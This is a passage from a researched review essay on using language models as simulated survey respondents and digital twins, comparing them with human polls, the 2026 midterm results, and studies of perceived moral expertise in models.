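The agents matched 68.85% of participants' answers to the General Social Survey. Participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers, so the agents' normalised accuracy, the ratio of the two, was 0.85, often quoted as 85%. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, or about 58% in raw agreement. The interview therefore added about 11 percentage points, roughly half the gap between the demographic agents and the participants' own consistency.

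Some of this gain may have come from interview questions that resembled survey questions, since an agent could then find the answer in the transcript without inferring anything. A revision titled *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* removed 27 of the 177 survey questions because of such overlaps. It also tested agents given a person's other survey answers, with or without the interview, and agents given a short paragraph in which the person described themselves.

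| Information in the prompt | General Social Survey, normalised accuracy | Personality, normalised correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Self-written paragraph | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Survey answers | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.86 | 0.77 |

On the 150 remaining questions, the interview agents outperformed the demographic agents by 0.09 instead of 0.14, or about seven percentage points of raw agreement. Survey answers worked almost as well as an interview and are cheaper to collect. The self-written paragraph predicted opinions no better than four demographic facts did, although it helped predict personality.

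The personality results need some care because, as Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, the Stanford team calculates correlations across the questions that one person answers, not across people. Most people's personality scores follow a similar pattern. In the *Twin-2K-500* sample, for example, agreeableness averages 4.00 out of 5 and neuroticism 2.71. An agent that gave everyone this average profile would correlate well with many participants without using any information specific to them. By average error, the agents with survey answers were closer to people's personality scores than the interview agents were (0.622 points against 0.665).

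In the economic games, players make decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger. The interview agents had a normalised correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.38 for agents with survey answers, but the size of the errors did not differ significantly between the types of agent compared. The researchers' most recent version, from 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5, and its agents still played more rationally than people did.

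The five experiments provide little evidence about the value of interviews, because every type of agent showed the same pattern of high correlations and exaggerated effects.

Much of the benefit remained when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, with normalised accuracy on the General Social Survey still at 0.79. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 0.84, so the model seems to predict opinions more from the facts in an interview than from how the person talks. The summary did worse on personality, at 0.70, perhaps because it lost the person's phrasing or some of the detail.

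The transcripts are private because two hours of someone's life story are hard to make anonymous, so other researchers can't fully check these results. Three members of the team have founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Gaps between groups

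Park and colleagues measured fairness by the difference in accuracy between the groups predicted best and worst. The table gives this difference in percentage points for the survey and in correlation for the other tasks.

| Groups compared by | Task | Demographics only | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | Survey | 12.35 | 7.85 |
| Political ideology | Personality | 0.165 | 0.063 |
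| Political ideology | Economic games | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Race | Survey | 3.33 | 2.08 |
| Race | Personality | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Race | Economic games | 0.043 | 0.040 |

The interviews narrowed the gaps between ideological groups considerably. They narrowed the gaps between racial groups less, and hardly changed those between men and women. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Park says that interviews contain people's idiosyncrasies, so models make race-based generalisations less often. The figures are consistent with this but don't establish it, because a model could stereotype every group and still predict them all equally well. The racial comparison is also imprecise, since the sample included only 53 Asian participants, and the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups is sensitive to chance when one of them is small.

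Giving a model more information about each person doesn't fully remove differences in accuracy between groups. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits.

### Twins built from 500 answers

The Columbia researchers collected the *Twin-2K-500* data for anyone to use in building and testing digital twins. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans each spent almost two and a half hours answering 500 questions covering demographics, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and buying choices. At the end, they answered 88 of the questions again, mostly ones from well-known experiments on errors of judgement. To create each twin, the researchers left out the answers to these 88 questions and put the person's other answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1-mini,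 a small OpenAI model.

The twins' accuracy on the held-back questions was 71.72% and the participants' own consistency was 81.72%, so the normalised accuracy was 0.88. That is higher than the Stanford figure but less impressive, because partial credit for near misses raised the score for random guessing to 59.17%, a normalised accuracy of 0.72. The twins' accuracy was a little over halfway between random guessing and the participants' own consistency. It stayed between about 68% and 72% with step-by-step reasoning, a larger model or fine-tuning on 500 participants.

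Many of the twins' wrong predictions came from answering better than people did. Participants had to estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations after seeing a high or low number, which normally pulls people's estimates towards it. But 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. In another question, participants could take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to protect against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins.

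These experiments were famous, and the study had no comparison with demographics alone. Peng and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first, therefore invited the same participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods, and 1,784 people took part. The researchers compared each person's answers with those of the person's twin, now built with GPT-4.1, on 164 preregistered outcomes.

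| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

With hundreds of a participant's answers, the model was only 0.002 more accurate than with demographics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation improved but remained low. Even a model with no personal information had a small positive correlation, because some participants saw different versions of a question and its predictions varied with the version.

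The twins' average answers were also inaccurate. Their mean answer to a question differed from the human mean by 0.352 standard deviations on average, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error of a survey of about ten people. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem, and neither did Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments. The highest correlation with any set-up was 0.232.

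The new studies also suggest that the twins sometimes repeated published findings. The default effect is people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one.

### High agreement and low correlation

Suppose a survey asks ten people whether they would return a lost wallet, and eight say yes and two say no. In one set of simulated twins, all ten say yes. In a second set, five say no, including the twins of both people who said no.

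| | Agreement with people | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All twins say yes | 80% | None (the twins' answers don't vary) |
| Five twins say no | 70% | 0.5 |

The identical twins match people's answers more often because they give the popular answer, which requires no knowledge of any individual. If people repeat their own answers 90% of the time, these twins have a normalised accuracy of 0.89, higher than the well-known figure of 0.85. But they don't help find the two people who would keep the wallet. The varied twins make more mistakes, but they narrow the search from ten people to five.

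Scales with many points can produce the same contrast. On a question about feeling a lack of control, Peng and colleagues found that using the full set of answers instead of demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became much better at telling who felt less in control than others, but hardly better at predicting each person's rating.

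Peng and colleagues also criticise the twins for varying too little. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the real people. This is a serious fault if researchers want a simulated sample with realistic disagreement, but it may not be one if they want to predict individuals. If predictions correlate with real answers at 0.2, their squared error is lowest when their standard deviation is a fifth of that of the real answers. A twin with little useful information about someone should therefore stay close to the average, because more distinctive answers would add error.

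Low correlations also limit how much researchers can reduce the number of human participants they need by combining them with twins. A correlation of 0.197 reduces that number by only about 4%, compared with about 2% for demographics alone. For the question about control, where the correlation was 0.555, the reduction would be 31%.

### Language models and a trained statistical method

Researchers who have hundreds of answers from each participant can use them without a language model. Ku and colleagues compared predictions made with and without one in their Taiwanese election study. The 28 questions in the prompt and the 14 to be predicted came from the same survey, although they call their test "cross-survey transfer". Each of the 14 had at least one related question among the 28. For instance, a model might have to predict someone's trust in political parties from their trust in other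 institutions.

The random forest, trained on about 960 respondents, beat the best language model by about six percentage points overall. It also beat the average of the three language models on 12 of 13 subjects. The table shows some of the results.

| Subject | Language models, average | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Which party would best improve welfare | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| The government's handling of COVID-19 | 62.7% | 65.8% |
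| Direction of relations with China | 58.6% | 70.5% |
| Economic outlook | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| Liking for the governing party (0 to 10) | 29.5% | 40.8% |
| Independence or unification (0 to 10) | 23.3% | 56.1% |

The language models did best on questions where opinions follow party loyalty, which the prompt included. They did worst on eleven-point scales, where exact matches are harder for any method. But the length of the scale can't explain their result on the independence question, since the forest got more than half of those answers exactly right. This question accounts for about 30% of the average gap between the language models and the forest.

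Ku and colleagues tentatively suggest that safety training may make the models hedge on such a sensitive subject. When they tested versions with the tendency to refuse removed, accuracy on the independence question rose from 12.0% to 18.5% for Gemma3 but fell from 28.2% to 18.6% for gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model. A simpler explanation is that the forest was trained on hundreds of people's answers on this scale. A language model may correctly infer that someone leans towards independence without being able to predict whether such a person usually picks 2, 4 or 5.

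Ku and colleagues used only one size of training sample, so their results don't show how few respondents the forest needs to match the language models. With 50 completed questionnaires instead of 960, the forest might well predict less accurately than the language models.

### What more information adds

The Stanford interviews improved predictions more than the Columbia questionnaires did, but the difference probably has more to do with the questions being predicted than with the interviews. Stanford's agents answered a general survey about society using an interview that covered many of the same topics, and agents given other answers from that survey did nearly as well. Columbia tested its twins on new experiments that often had little to do with the information they had been given about the person. The twins' correlations were higher for outcomes related to personality and social understanding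 than for politics or for questions where one answer makes a person look good. Twins tend to choose that answer more often than people do.

Knowing a person's answers to related questions may help a model predict their opinions more than their tastes. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes work by Nicole Meister, a Stanford graduate student, on predicting the answers of whole groups. Giving a model a group's answers to related questions helped more with opinions than with preferences. Meister's explanation is that someone who thinks self-driving cars are bad probably distrusts other technology too, whereas knowing that someone likes war books is little help in predicting whether they like mysteries. The same reasoning should apply to individuals, though her study did not test them.

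Results are similar in market research, which depends heavily on tastes. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compared digital twins built from demographics with twins that also had an interview transcript. The interviews clearly made the twins' written comments on advertising more like the real people's, but the gains in predicting ratings and rankings were small enough to be due to chance. Twins given interviews in which an AI asked follow-up questions predicted ratings and rankings no better than twins given interviews with fixed questions.

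The relevance of the information seems to matter more than its length. Peng and colleagues replaced 128,000 characters of answers with a summary a tenth as long and got very similar results. Park and colleagues note that it would not be worthwhile to collect interviews about fashion to predict answers about exercise. A researcher who already has people's answers on a related subject can add them to the prompt at little cost. Collecting new interviews is harder to justify. The Stanford team paid each participant at least $90, which would be enough to ask people many questions directly.

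## Tests against new polls and elections in 2026

Most of the studies so far compared simulated answers with surveys that were already public, so a model might have seen some of the results in training. Several tests in 2026 avoided this problem. The Pew Research Center simulated two of its own surveys within days of finishing them, and two teams used simulated voters to forecast the midterm elections of November 2026. By then, simulated polls had become a public concern. In *Why 2026 is an unusually tricky year for polls*, Pew's president listed the spread of surveys that question no humans among the new difficulties of that year's campaign (Dimock, 2026).

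### A simulated copy of Pew's panel

For *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published on 30 September 2026, Athena Chapekis, Aaron Smith and four colleagues at Pew built digital twins of people in the American Trends Panel, a standing group of randomly selected American adults who answer regular surveys. The team simulated three of these surveys, which Pew calls waves.

| Wave | Twins | Some of the subjects | Average error, percentage points |
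|---|---|---|---|
| 185, January | 6,700 | Trump administration, immigration officers, data centres | 11.3 |
| 190, March | 3,398 | International relations, knowledge of the Constitution | 14.7 |
| 192, April | 4,981 | Presidential approval, Iran, sleep | 11.2 |

The main model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at a low reasoning setting, which limits how much it works through before answering. Pew's account of its method describes four steps:

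1. The prompt gives the model a profile of one panelist. It covers demographic facts, party, ideology, county, religious attendance and voting in 2022 and 2024, plus 71 items from a 2025 survey of political attitudes, such as whether most people can be trusted.
2. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, adds an "expert reflection", a short commentary on the profile in the role of a social scientist.
3. Opus answers the survey one question at a time, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next question. The twin gets the same question order, version and language as the real panelist.
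4. The researchers apply survey weights, as they would with people. If a group makes up 10% of the sample but 20% of the population, for example, each of its members counts double.

Opus can't have read the results of the March and April waves, because Pew started each simulation right after the real survey closed. The January wave is a slightly weaker test, since the researchers also used it to try out different set-ups. Older results could still have helped with all three, because Pew had asked more than 120 of the questions before. But the average error on those questions was 12 points, the same as on the surveys overall. So there is no sign that the older results helped, although the repeated questions may have differed from the new ones in other ways.

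### Republicans and Black adults

Across the three waves, the average error was 12.4 points. Pew also calculated it for each main group.

| Group | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 16.1 |
| Black adults | 15.1 |
| Hispanic adults | 13.9 |
| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 13.6 |
| No education beyond high school | 13.6 |
| Asian adults | 13.5 |
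| White adults | 12.5 |
| College graduates | 11.9 |

The error for each party is larger than the error for the whole population. This can happen when a model overestimates one party's percentage on a question and underestimates the other's, because the errors partly cancel out in the total. A company that checked only its national percentages would miss some of these errors.

Percentages for small groups are less reliable, which may add to the error for Black adults. Small group size can't explain the result for Republicans, who make up a large part of the panel. In some comparisons in the *Nature* study, by contrast, GPT-4 forecast treatment effects more accurately for Republican samples.

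Some of the errors look like stereotypes. Opus predicted that 97% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, but only 42% said they were in the real survey. For all other adults, it predicted 22% and the real figure was 25%, so it put the gap between the two groups at 75 points instead of 17. Opus also predicted that 72% of Hispanic adults would say it was extremely important for schools to teach Spanish, but only 32% did.

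### Unanimous answers and unused options

Opus often gave nearly all the simulated people the same opinion. It predicted that 98% of Americans think China gains more than the United States from trade between the two countries, but Pew found that 42% do. All of the simulated people said that China's influence in the world was growing, compared with 62% of real people. Among simulated Democrats, 86% said it is bad for the country that some people have over a billion dollars. Among real Democrats, 45% said this and another 45% said it is neither good nor bad.

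This is an extreme case of the lack of variety that other researchers found in simulated respondents. On 47% of the questions, there was at least one option that no twin chose, while the human panelists used every option on every question. Opus tended to avoid the ends of scales. None of the twins said that "honest" or "mentally sharp" described President Trump very well, though between a tenth and a quarter of people say this of such phrases. But when asked about 13 national problems, the twins called several "very big" more often than people did.

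One possible cause is that each twin gives a single answer. Suppose everyone in a group has a 42% chance of choosing "China" and a smaller chance of choosing each other option. If every twin picks its most likely answer, the simulated poll result is 100% for China, even though the model's probabilities are exactly right. Differences between the twins' profiles should prevent this, but only where they change the most likely answer.

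Opus was also wrong about which answers are most common. When asked about sleep, 54% of people said they get seven to nine hours a night and 39% said five or six. Among the simulated twins, 31% said seven to nine and 69% said five or six. Across the four options, the twins' shares were off by an average of 15 points. Guessing 25% for each option would have been worse, with an average error of 21.5 points. But on how often people have trouble falling asleep, guessing equal shares for the five options would have been better, with an average error of 11.8 points compared with 16.4 for the twins.

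### Too much knowledge

The twins also answered too many factual questions correctly. Pew reports that people got about half of the 13 factual questions in the waves right, while the twins got about 80% right.

| Correct answer | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| The First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press | 52% | 98% |
| NATO's members are mainly in Europe and North America | 58% | 98% |
| Ukraine is not a member of NATO | 46% | 76% |
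| Greenland is a territory of Denmark | 63% | 82% |
| The Constitution does not protect the press from private companies | 33% | 30% |

When a twin didn't answer a factual question correctly, it nearly always chose "not sure" rather than a wrong answer. The simulation therefore can't show which mistaken beliefs are common, which is often the reason for asking such questions. On opinion questions, the twins chose "not sure" only 4% of the time, compared with 16% for people. Both problems occurred even though the prompt told the model that a realistic respondent may not know about some topics and may get facts wrong.

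### Opinions that had changed

Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that approval of Trump among the twins was 46% in both January and April, while in Pew's real surveys it fell from 37% to 34%. Real approval had last been as high as 46% in February 2025, at the start of his second term. The real decline was mainly among Republicans, whose approval had fallen to 69% by April, while 88% of simulated Republicans still approved. Among Democrats, the twins' approval was within three points of the real figure in both waves.

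An outdated picture of Republicans might explain this error, since neither the model's training text nor the 2025 profiles could contain the later decline. But Opus also predicted too much agreement among Republicans on events that were new to it. It predicted that 93% of Republicans would approve of American strikes against Iran, in a conflict that began on 28 February 2026, but 67% did. Its prediction for Democrats, 9%, was exactly right. Party loyalty seems to have predicted Democrats' views of the strikes well, but not those of the third of Republicans who didn't approve.

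The errors did not always favour Trump's side. Only 35% of simulated Republicans found it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces at work, compared with 67% of real ones. A correction that moved all Republican answers away from Trump would have made this prediction worse.

### A different model and a different public

Pew's main results come from one model with one set of instructions, so they may not apply to other simulations. Pew also ran a second model, GPT-5.1, on the January wave. Its average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Opus. The two models were most accurate on almost entirely different questions.

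| Answer | People | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| Their side in politics has been losing more than winning | 63% | 63% | 100% |
| Most big issues have clear solutions | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Republicans in Congress must support Trump's policies | 38% | 19% | 73% |
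| Approve of Trump very strongly (his 2024 voters) | 65% | 46% | 88% |

GPT-5.1 tended to predict answers at the ends of scales, while Opus tended to predict answers in the middle. An analyst using only GPT-5.1 would have described Trump's voters as fervent, and one using only Opus would have described half of them as lukewarm. Neither would have known that the models disagreed. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) also lists the questions on which at least one model came within five points. One of these was about officers' face coverings. Opus missed it by 21 points, so the close prediction must have come from GPT-5.1.

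Two human surveys also disagree, but by much less if they use the same method. For a wave of 5,119 people in February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of sampling error of 1.6 points. That margin is 1.96 standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.8 points, and for the difference between two such surveys it is √2 times as large, or about 1.15. If the differences follow a bell curve, their average size is

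√(2/π) × 1.15 ≈ 0.9 points

for answers that about half of people give, and less for rarer or more common ones. The twins' average error was more than ten times that. Even this comparison is generous to them, because each twin copies a person who took the real survey. A second human survey would differ from the first partly because it reached different people, and the twins don't have that excuse.

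Polling organisations word questions and find respondents differently, so their results can differ by more than 0.9 points. Their polls can also all be wrong in the same direction, as they were in the midterms.

### What defenders can reply

Pew has a stake in the result because it runs a human panel, and its policy is that "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys" (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*). Pew published details of its method and the errors, which makes the findings easier to check, but a seller of simulated polls could still object that a different set-up would have done better.

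Pew partly concedes this, noting that asking a model directly for a whole population's percentages is generally more accurate than adding up individual answers. Its researchers used twins to see for whom and on which questions the simulation fails, and because separate estimates for each group may be inconsistent with one another. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) propose the direct method for political questions and compare its results with those of the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. A company that sells only national percentages could reasonably say that Pew tested a different product.

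Companies that sell simulated individuals can't give that reply. Ben Warner, co-founder of the British firm Electric Twin, told Silver Bulletin in *AI polls are fake polls* that the firm's task is to take a large amount of data on, say, 5,000 people and predict their response to another question. Pew did much the same, using dozens of earlier answers from each person. It did not use long interviews, which had improved the Stanford agents' predictions, but few clients would have such interviews.

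Another reply is that newer models will make smaller errors. Pew accepts that this is possible, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In experiments that copied popular industry methods, Morris and colleagues found that using newer models, combining models or adding live news did not help, and some of these changes made the answers worse. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. These results come from Verasight, which has a commercial interest in human surveys, so they need independent confirmation.

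Simulation may plausibly work better on subjects where opinion is stable, but stability doesn't guarantee accuracy. A British pollster told New Statesman (2026) that simulation might serve for a routine market research tracker but would fail on anything novel. Porter (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters*, likewise expects more trouble in politics than in consumer research, where opinions of a household product may hardly change in six months. But Pew's twins did badly on sleep, and their error on repeated questions was 12 points however much opinion had changed. Verasight (2026) tested questions from across the polling industry and found an average error of 14.5 points on single-answer questions, with smaller errors on politics than on personal experience and behaviour. One possible reason is that models are trained on a great deal of text about what Republicans think of Trump and perhaps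 much less about how ordinary people sleep.

*Silver Bulletin* objects that even an accurate simulation only processes what is already in the model and the prompt, while a poll collects new information from people. The twins' constant figure for Trump's approval is a good example. This doesn't make simulations useless. Weather forecasts are useful even though they are also calculated from earlier measurements. If a simulation reliably predicted new answers from recent human ones, it could replace some interviews, though not the ones it depends on.

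### Choosing the set-up afterwards

The search for a better set-up creates a problem of its own, which statisticians call analytic flexibility. Researchers can make many reasonable choices in a study, and if the result depends on them, they can find a set-up that seems to work by trying enough of them. Someone who compares three models, four prompts, two reasoning settings and two lengths of profile has 48 possible simulations. Suppose that each has a 10% chance of coming within two points of a real poll by luck, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then

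1 − 0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 99%

Real set-ups share many of their errors, so the true chance would be lower. But Pew's two models gave opposite impressions of Republicans, and Bisbee and colleagues found that small wording changes altered ChatGPT's answers. A report of one accurate simulation is therefore weak evidence unless readers know how many others the researchers ran.

*Polling after the 2026 midterms*, from the Florida television station FOX 13, reports that the station's AI-assisted model put the Republican candidate for governor 1.1 points ahead. He won by 1.3, while the final polls had him ahead by four or five. On election day the station's political editor said the race could be about this close. But the 1.1-point figure was the most likely scenario from several runs, and the inputs included real polls and the station's own turnout calculations. The station warns that one close result doesn't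 show that a model will usually beat polling.

Commercial claims are also difficult to assess. *No people, no problem* (Albergotti, 2024) describes Aaru, a start-up that simulates about 5,000 voters in under two minutes for less than a tenth of the price of a human survey. Its simulation of a New York primary in June 2024 came within 371 votes of the result, and a co-founder predicted that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election. That November, Aaru wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win the presidency. *Political Pollsters Are Trying to Save Money by Polling AI* (Al-Sibai) reports that the company maintained its methods were still superior. Two forecasts are too few to test that claim, and most of Aaru's clients did not disclose that they used it. An outsider would need to see all of its predictions, including the wrong ones.

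Preregistration would make such claims easier to judge. Before a survey begins, researchers would publish the prompt, profile data, settings, number of runs and measure of error. They could also register the set-up for a model that doesn't exist yet, such as a named company's next release, and then run it without changes. This would answer the complaint that every evaluation is out of date by the time it appears, and nobody could adjust the prompt after seeing the answers. Pew's design offers some of the same protection, because the researchers tried out set-ups on the January wave and then ran two new waves. The error in April was almost the same as in January, so their choice of set-up probably didn't make the January result look much better than it should have.

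### Fourteen Senate races

An election is a particularly clear test because nobody can know the result when the simulation runs. In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight's G. Elliott Morris, Benjamin Leff and Peter Enns forecast 14 competitive races and froze their predictions five weeks before election day. They drew 1,000 personas per state from a detailed table of the population, adjusted to match the 2024 results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. The researchers compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same day.

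| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error of the margin, points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans, points | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The margin is the gap between the two main candidates. To get the root-mean-square error, the researchers square the error in each race, average the squares and take the square root, so large misses count heavily. Squared, it splits into two parts:

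RMSE² = (average lean)² + (spread of the errors around that lean)²

The spread is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or about 5.1 points, for the polls. Much of the simulation's disadvantage therefore came from a stronger overall lean towards Republicans. It was only a little worse than the polls at identifying which states would be better for Democrats than the national pattern suggested.

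The simulation failed to beat the polls even though the polls were less accurate than usual. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) finds that they understated the Democrats' margin by about four points on average in 27 races for governor and the Senate, and by nearly nine in the Texas and Georgia Senate races. Morris (2026), *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculates that the polls' average miss in one direction was 3.5 points, the fourth largest since 1998.

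These errors are smaller than the 12.4 points in Pew's study, but they are measured differently. If 1% of voters switch from one party to the other, each party's share changes by one point and the margin by two, so an error of 8.3 points in a margin is only about four points in each candidate's share. Voting is also easier to predict than many opinions, because Verasight's personas came from a table that already reflected how each state had voted in 2024.

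That starting point may also have caused some of the error. The simulation did worst among young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose choices are harder to infer from the last election. Morris similarly thinks the pollsters who surveyed real people reached the right ones but misjudged who would vote, especially where they relied most on past voting.

The simulation got the direction of most differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79 with a large survey of voters, but it understated their size. Pew's twins had often overstated it. This may be partly because the two studies collected answers differently. Verasight recorded probabilities, so a persona with a 60% chance of voting Democratic added 0.6 of a Democratic vote, whereas a twin that must pick one answer would add a full vote. The studies also used different models and profiles, so this explanation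 is untested.

Verasight had a commercial reason to want the simulation to do badly, and Morris also runs a poll with the company. Freezing the forecasts prevented the team from changing them after the results, but not from choosing a weaker method at the start. The difference was also modest, as the simulation predicted one fewer winner correctly. The 14 races were not independent tests, because the same national swing affected all of them, and the vote counts were still preliminary. The result is good evidence that this simulation was no substitute for polls, but weaker evidence about how much worse it would be in another election.

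### The national House vote

An academic forecast made the opposite error. *Polling Without People* (2026), by Danielius Jonaitis, Brendan Corcoran and colleagues, simulated one week of polling for the House of Representatives as part of a series of midterm forecasts in the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics*. Two of those colleagues, Cerina and Duch, had written in *The 2024 U.S. Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* (2024) that estimates from AI polling were "broadly exchangeable" with those of other pollsters.

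Their new personas had life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, news. The model worked through several stages, based on research into how people answer survey questions, before predicting whether each persona would vote and for whom. The researchers then estimated how each type of person would vote and weighted the estimates by how common that type is in each district. The added detail moved the forecast towards the Democrats compared with using demographics alone. Personas who received news leaned further that way than those who didn't, though with a lot of uncertainty.

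The simulation gave Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, while the polling average at the time gave them 8.7. Jonaitis and colleagues treated the polls as the better guide and described a leftward bias in the simulation. Based on the count, Morris expected a final Democratic lead of about 14 points, which would make the simulation nearly five points too high and the polling average about five points too low.

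A single national figure is weak evidence about which method is better, particularly when the two errors are similar in size. The direction of the errors is more informative. Verasight's simulated voters leaned too far towards Republicans in the Senate races, and Jonaitis and colleagues' leaned too far towards Democrats in the House vote. Pollsters sometimes correct for a lean that has appeared in several elections. Simulated voters might need a new correction for each model or prompt, as forecasts of experiments do, and might need it before there is an election result to measure the lean against.

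## What agreement with people shows about moral competence

No outcome settles whether a moral verdict is right in the way an election result settles whether a forecast was right, so a model could predict people's verdicts accurately and still judge badly. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

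The distinction between moral competence and a record of acceptable answers matters most in situations that nobody has tested. UAB, a co-author's university, gives the example of a model that allocates organ transplants. No hospital could test the model on every possible combination of patients in advance. Evidence of competence would give reason to expect good decisions about new patients, whereas a record of acceptable answers may reflect only the cases that were tested.

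### Explanations that people preferred

Much of the evidence offered for models' moral competence comes from blind comparisons, in which people rate moral explanations without knowing who or what wrote them. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 American adults compared explanations by GPT-4 with explanations by students. The explanations covered five acts that harmed someone or something, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five that broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.

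The researchers collected explanations from 68 students on an introductory philosophy course and kept the best one for each act. They limited GPT-4 to 600 characters and used its first answer for each act. Participants saw the two explanations side by side and answered ten questions about them, such as which author seemed more intelligent. They could also choose "no preference". For eight of the questions, the table shows the number of pairs, out of ten, in which participants chose GPT-4 minus the number in which they chose the student, averaged over participants.

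| Question | Average lead for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Agree with more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| Better person | 1.08 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 |

Aharoni and colleagues combined all ten questions into one quality score and report a large effect, r = 0.64. That figure reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, not by how much. GPT-4's median lead was 1.4 pairs out of ten, so a typical participant still preferred the student's explanation in many pairs.

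Only seven participants guessed, before anyone told them, that some of the explanations had a non-human source. Once they knew, the typical participant correctly identified GPT-4's explanation in seven of the ten pairs, and accuracy ranged from 58% to 82% across the acts. About 70% mentioned word choice as a clue, and the same share mentioned length. GPT-4's explanations averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324.

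*AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and three colleagues, compared language models with an expert as well as with ordinary people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults in the first study rated explanations by GPT-3.5 Turbo a little above those of other people. In the second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, given either by GPT-4o or by Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, while the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

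In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maximilian Maier, who studies moral biases in models, describes the advantage over Appiah as slight. Yet the preprint, as quoted in Scientific American, concluded that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The title of the published article refers only to *perceived* expertise.

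### Why a preferred answer may not be a better one

Style may explain some of these ratings, but probably not all of them. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, makes the objection in its title. Another comparison with Appiah, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced the problem by showing GPT-4 one of his replies as an example to follow. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the raters included 18 ethics experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), 69 business students and 100 people recruited online. In *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, Falk writes that the chatbots "seem to do just fine" in the two comparisons with Appiah's column.

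Ratings also vary with who people think wrote the text. In *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), 230 people judged short justifications written by humans and by two versions of GPT-3.5. In emotionally charged dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, participants agreed more with the models' justifications. But they agreed less with texts they believed a machine had written. This belief may have lowered their opinion of the text, or they may have guessed "machine" when they already disagreed with it. The peer-reviewed version, *A moral Turing test*, reports the same preference for texts that participants thought were human, whatever the real source.

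The more basic problem is that raters tend to favour answers they already agree with. Aharoni and colleagues' participants agreed with GPT-4 more often than with the students. A model that has learned what most people think can give the popular answer, and raters drawn from the same population will probably approve of it. Asking which answers people prefer therefore partly tests, once again, how well the model predicts their views. If the raters share a mistaken belief, they will tend to rate advice that repeats it highly.

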